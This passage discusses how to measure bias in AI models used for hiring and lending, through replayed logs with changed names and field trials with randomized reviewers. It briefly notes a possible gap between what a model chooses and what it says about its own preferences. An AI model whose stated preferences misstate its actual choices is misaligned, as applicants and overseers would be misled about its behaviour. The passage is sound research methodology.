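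Logs can supply the missing frequencies. A company could replay its own past applications with the names changed and record how often the final recommendation differs. Outsiders usually can't do this because, as OpenAI points out, developers can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still useful forecasts. Those collections may not help much with hiring and lending, where companies run models inside their own software.

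Measuring the effect on applicants requires a field trial. An employer could send matched applications through its whole hiring system and randomly choose which reviewers see the model's advice. Comparing their decisions with those of the other reviewers would show how much the model's preference affects the final decision. To measure the gap between what the model chooses and what it says, researchers would also have to ask it directly about its preferences within the same system, because a company's instructions may change both.
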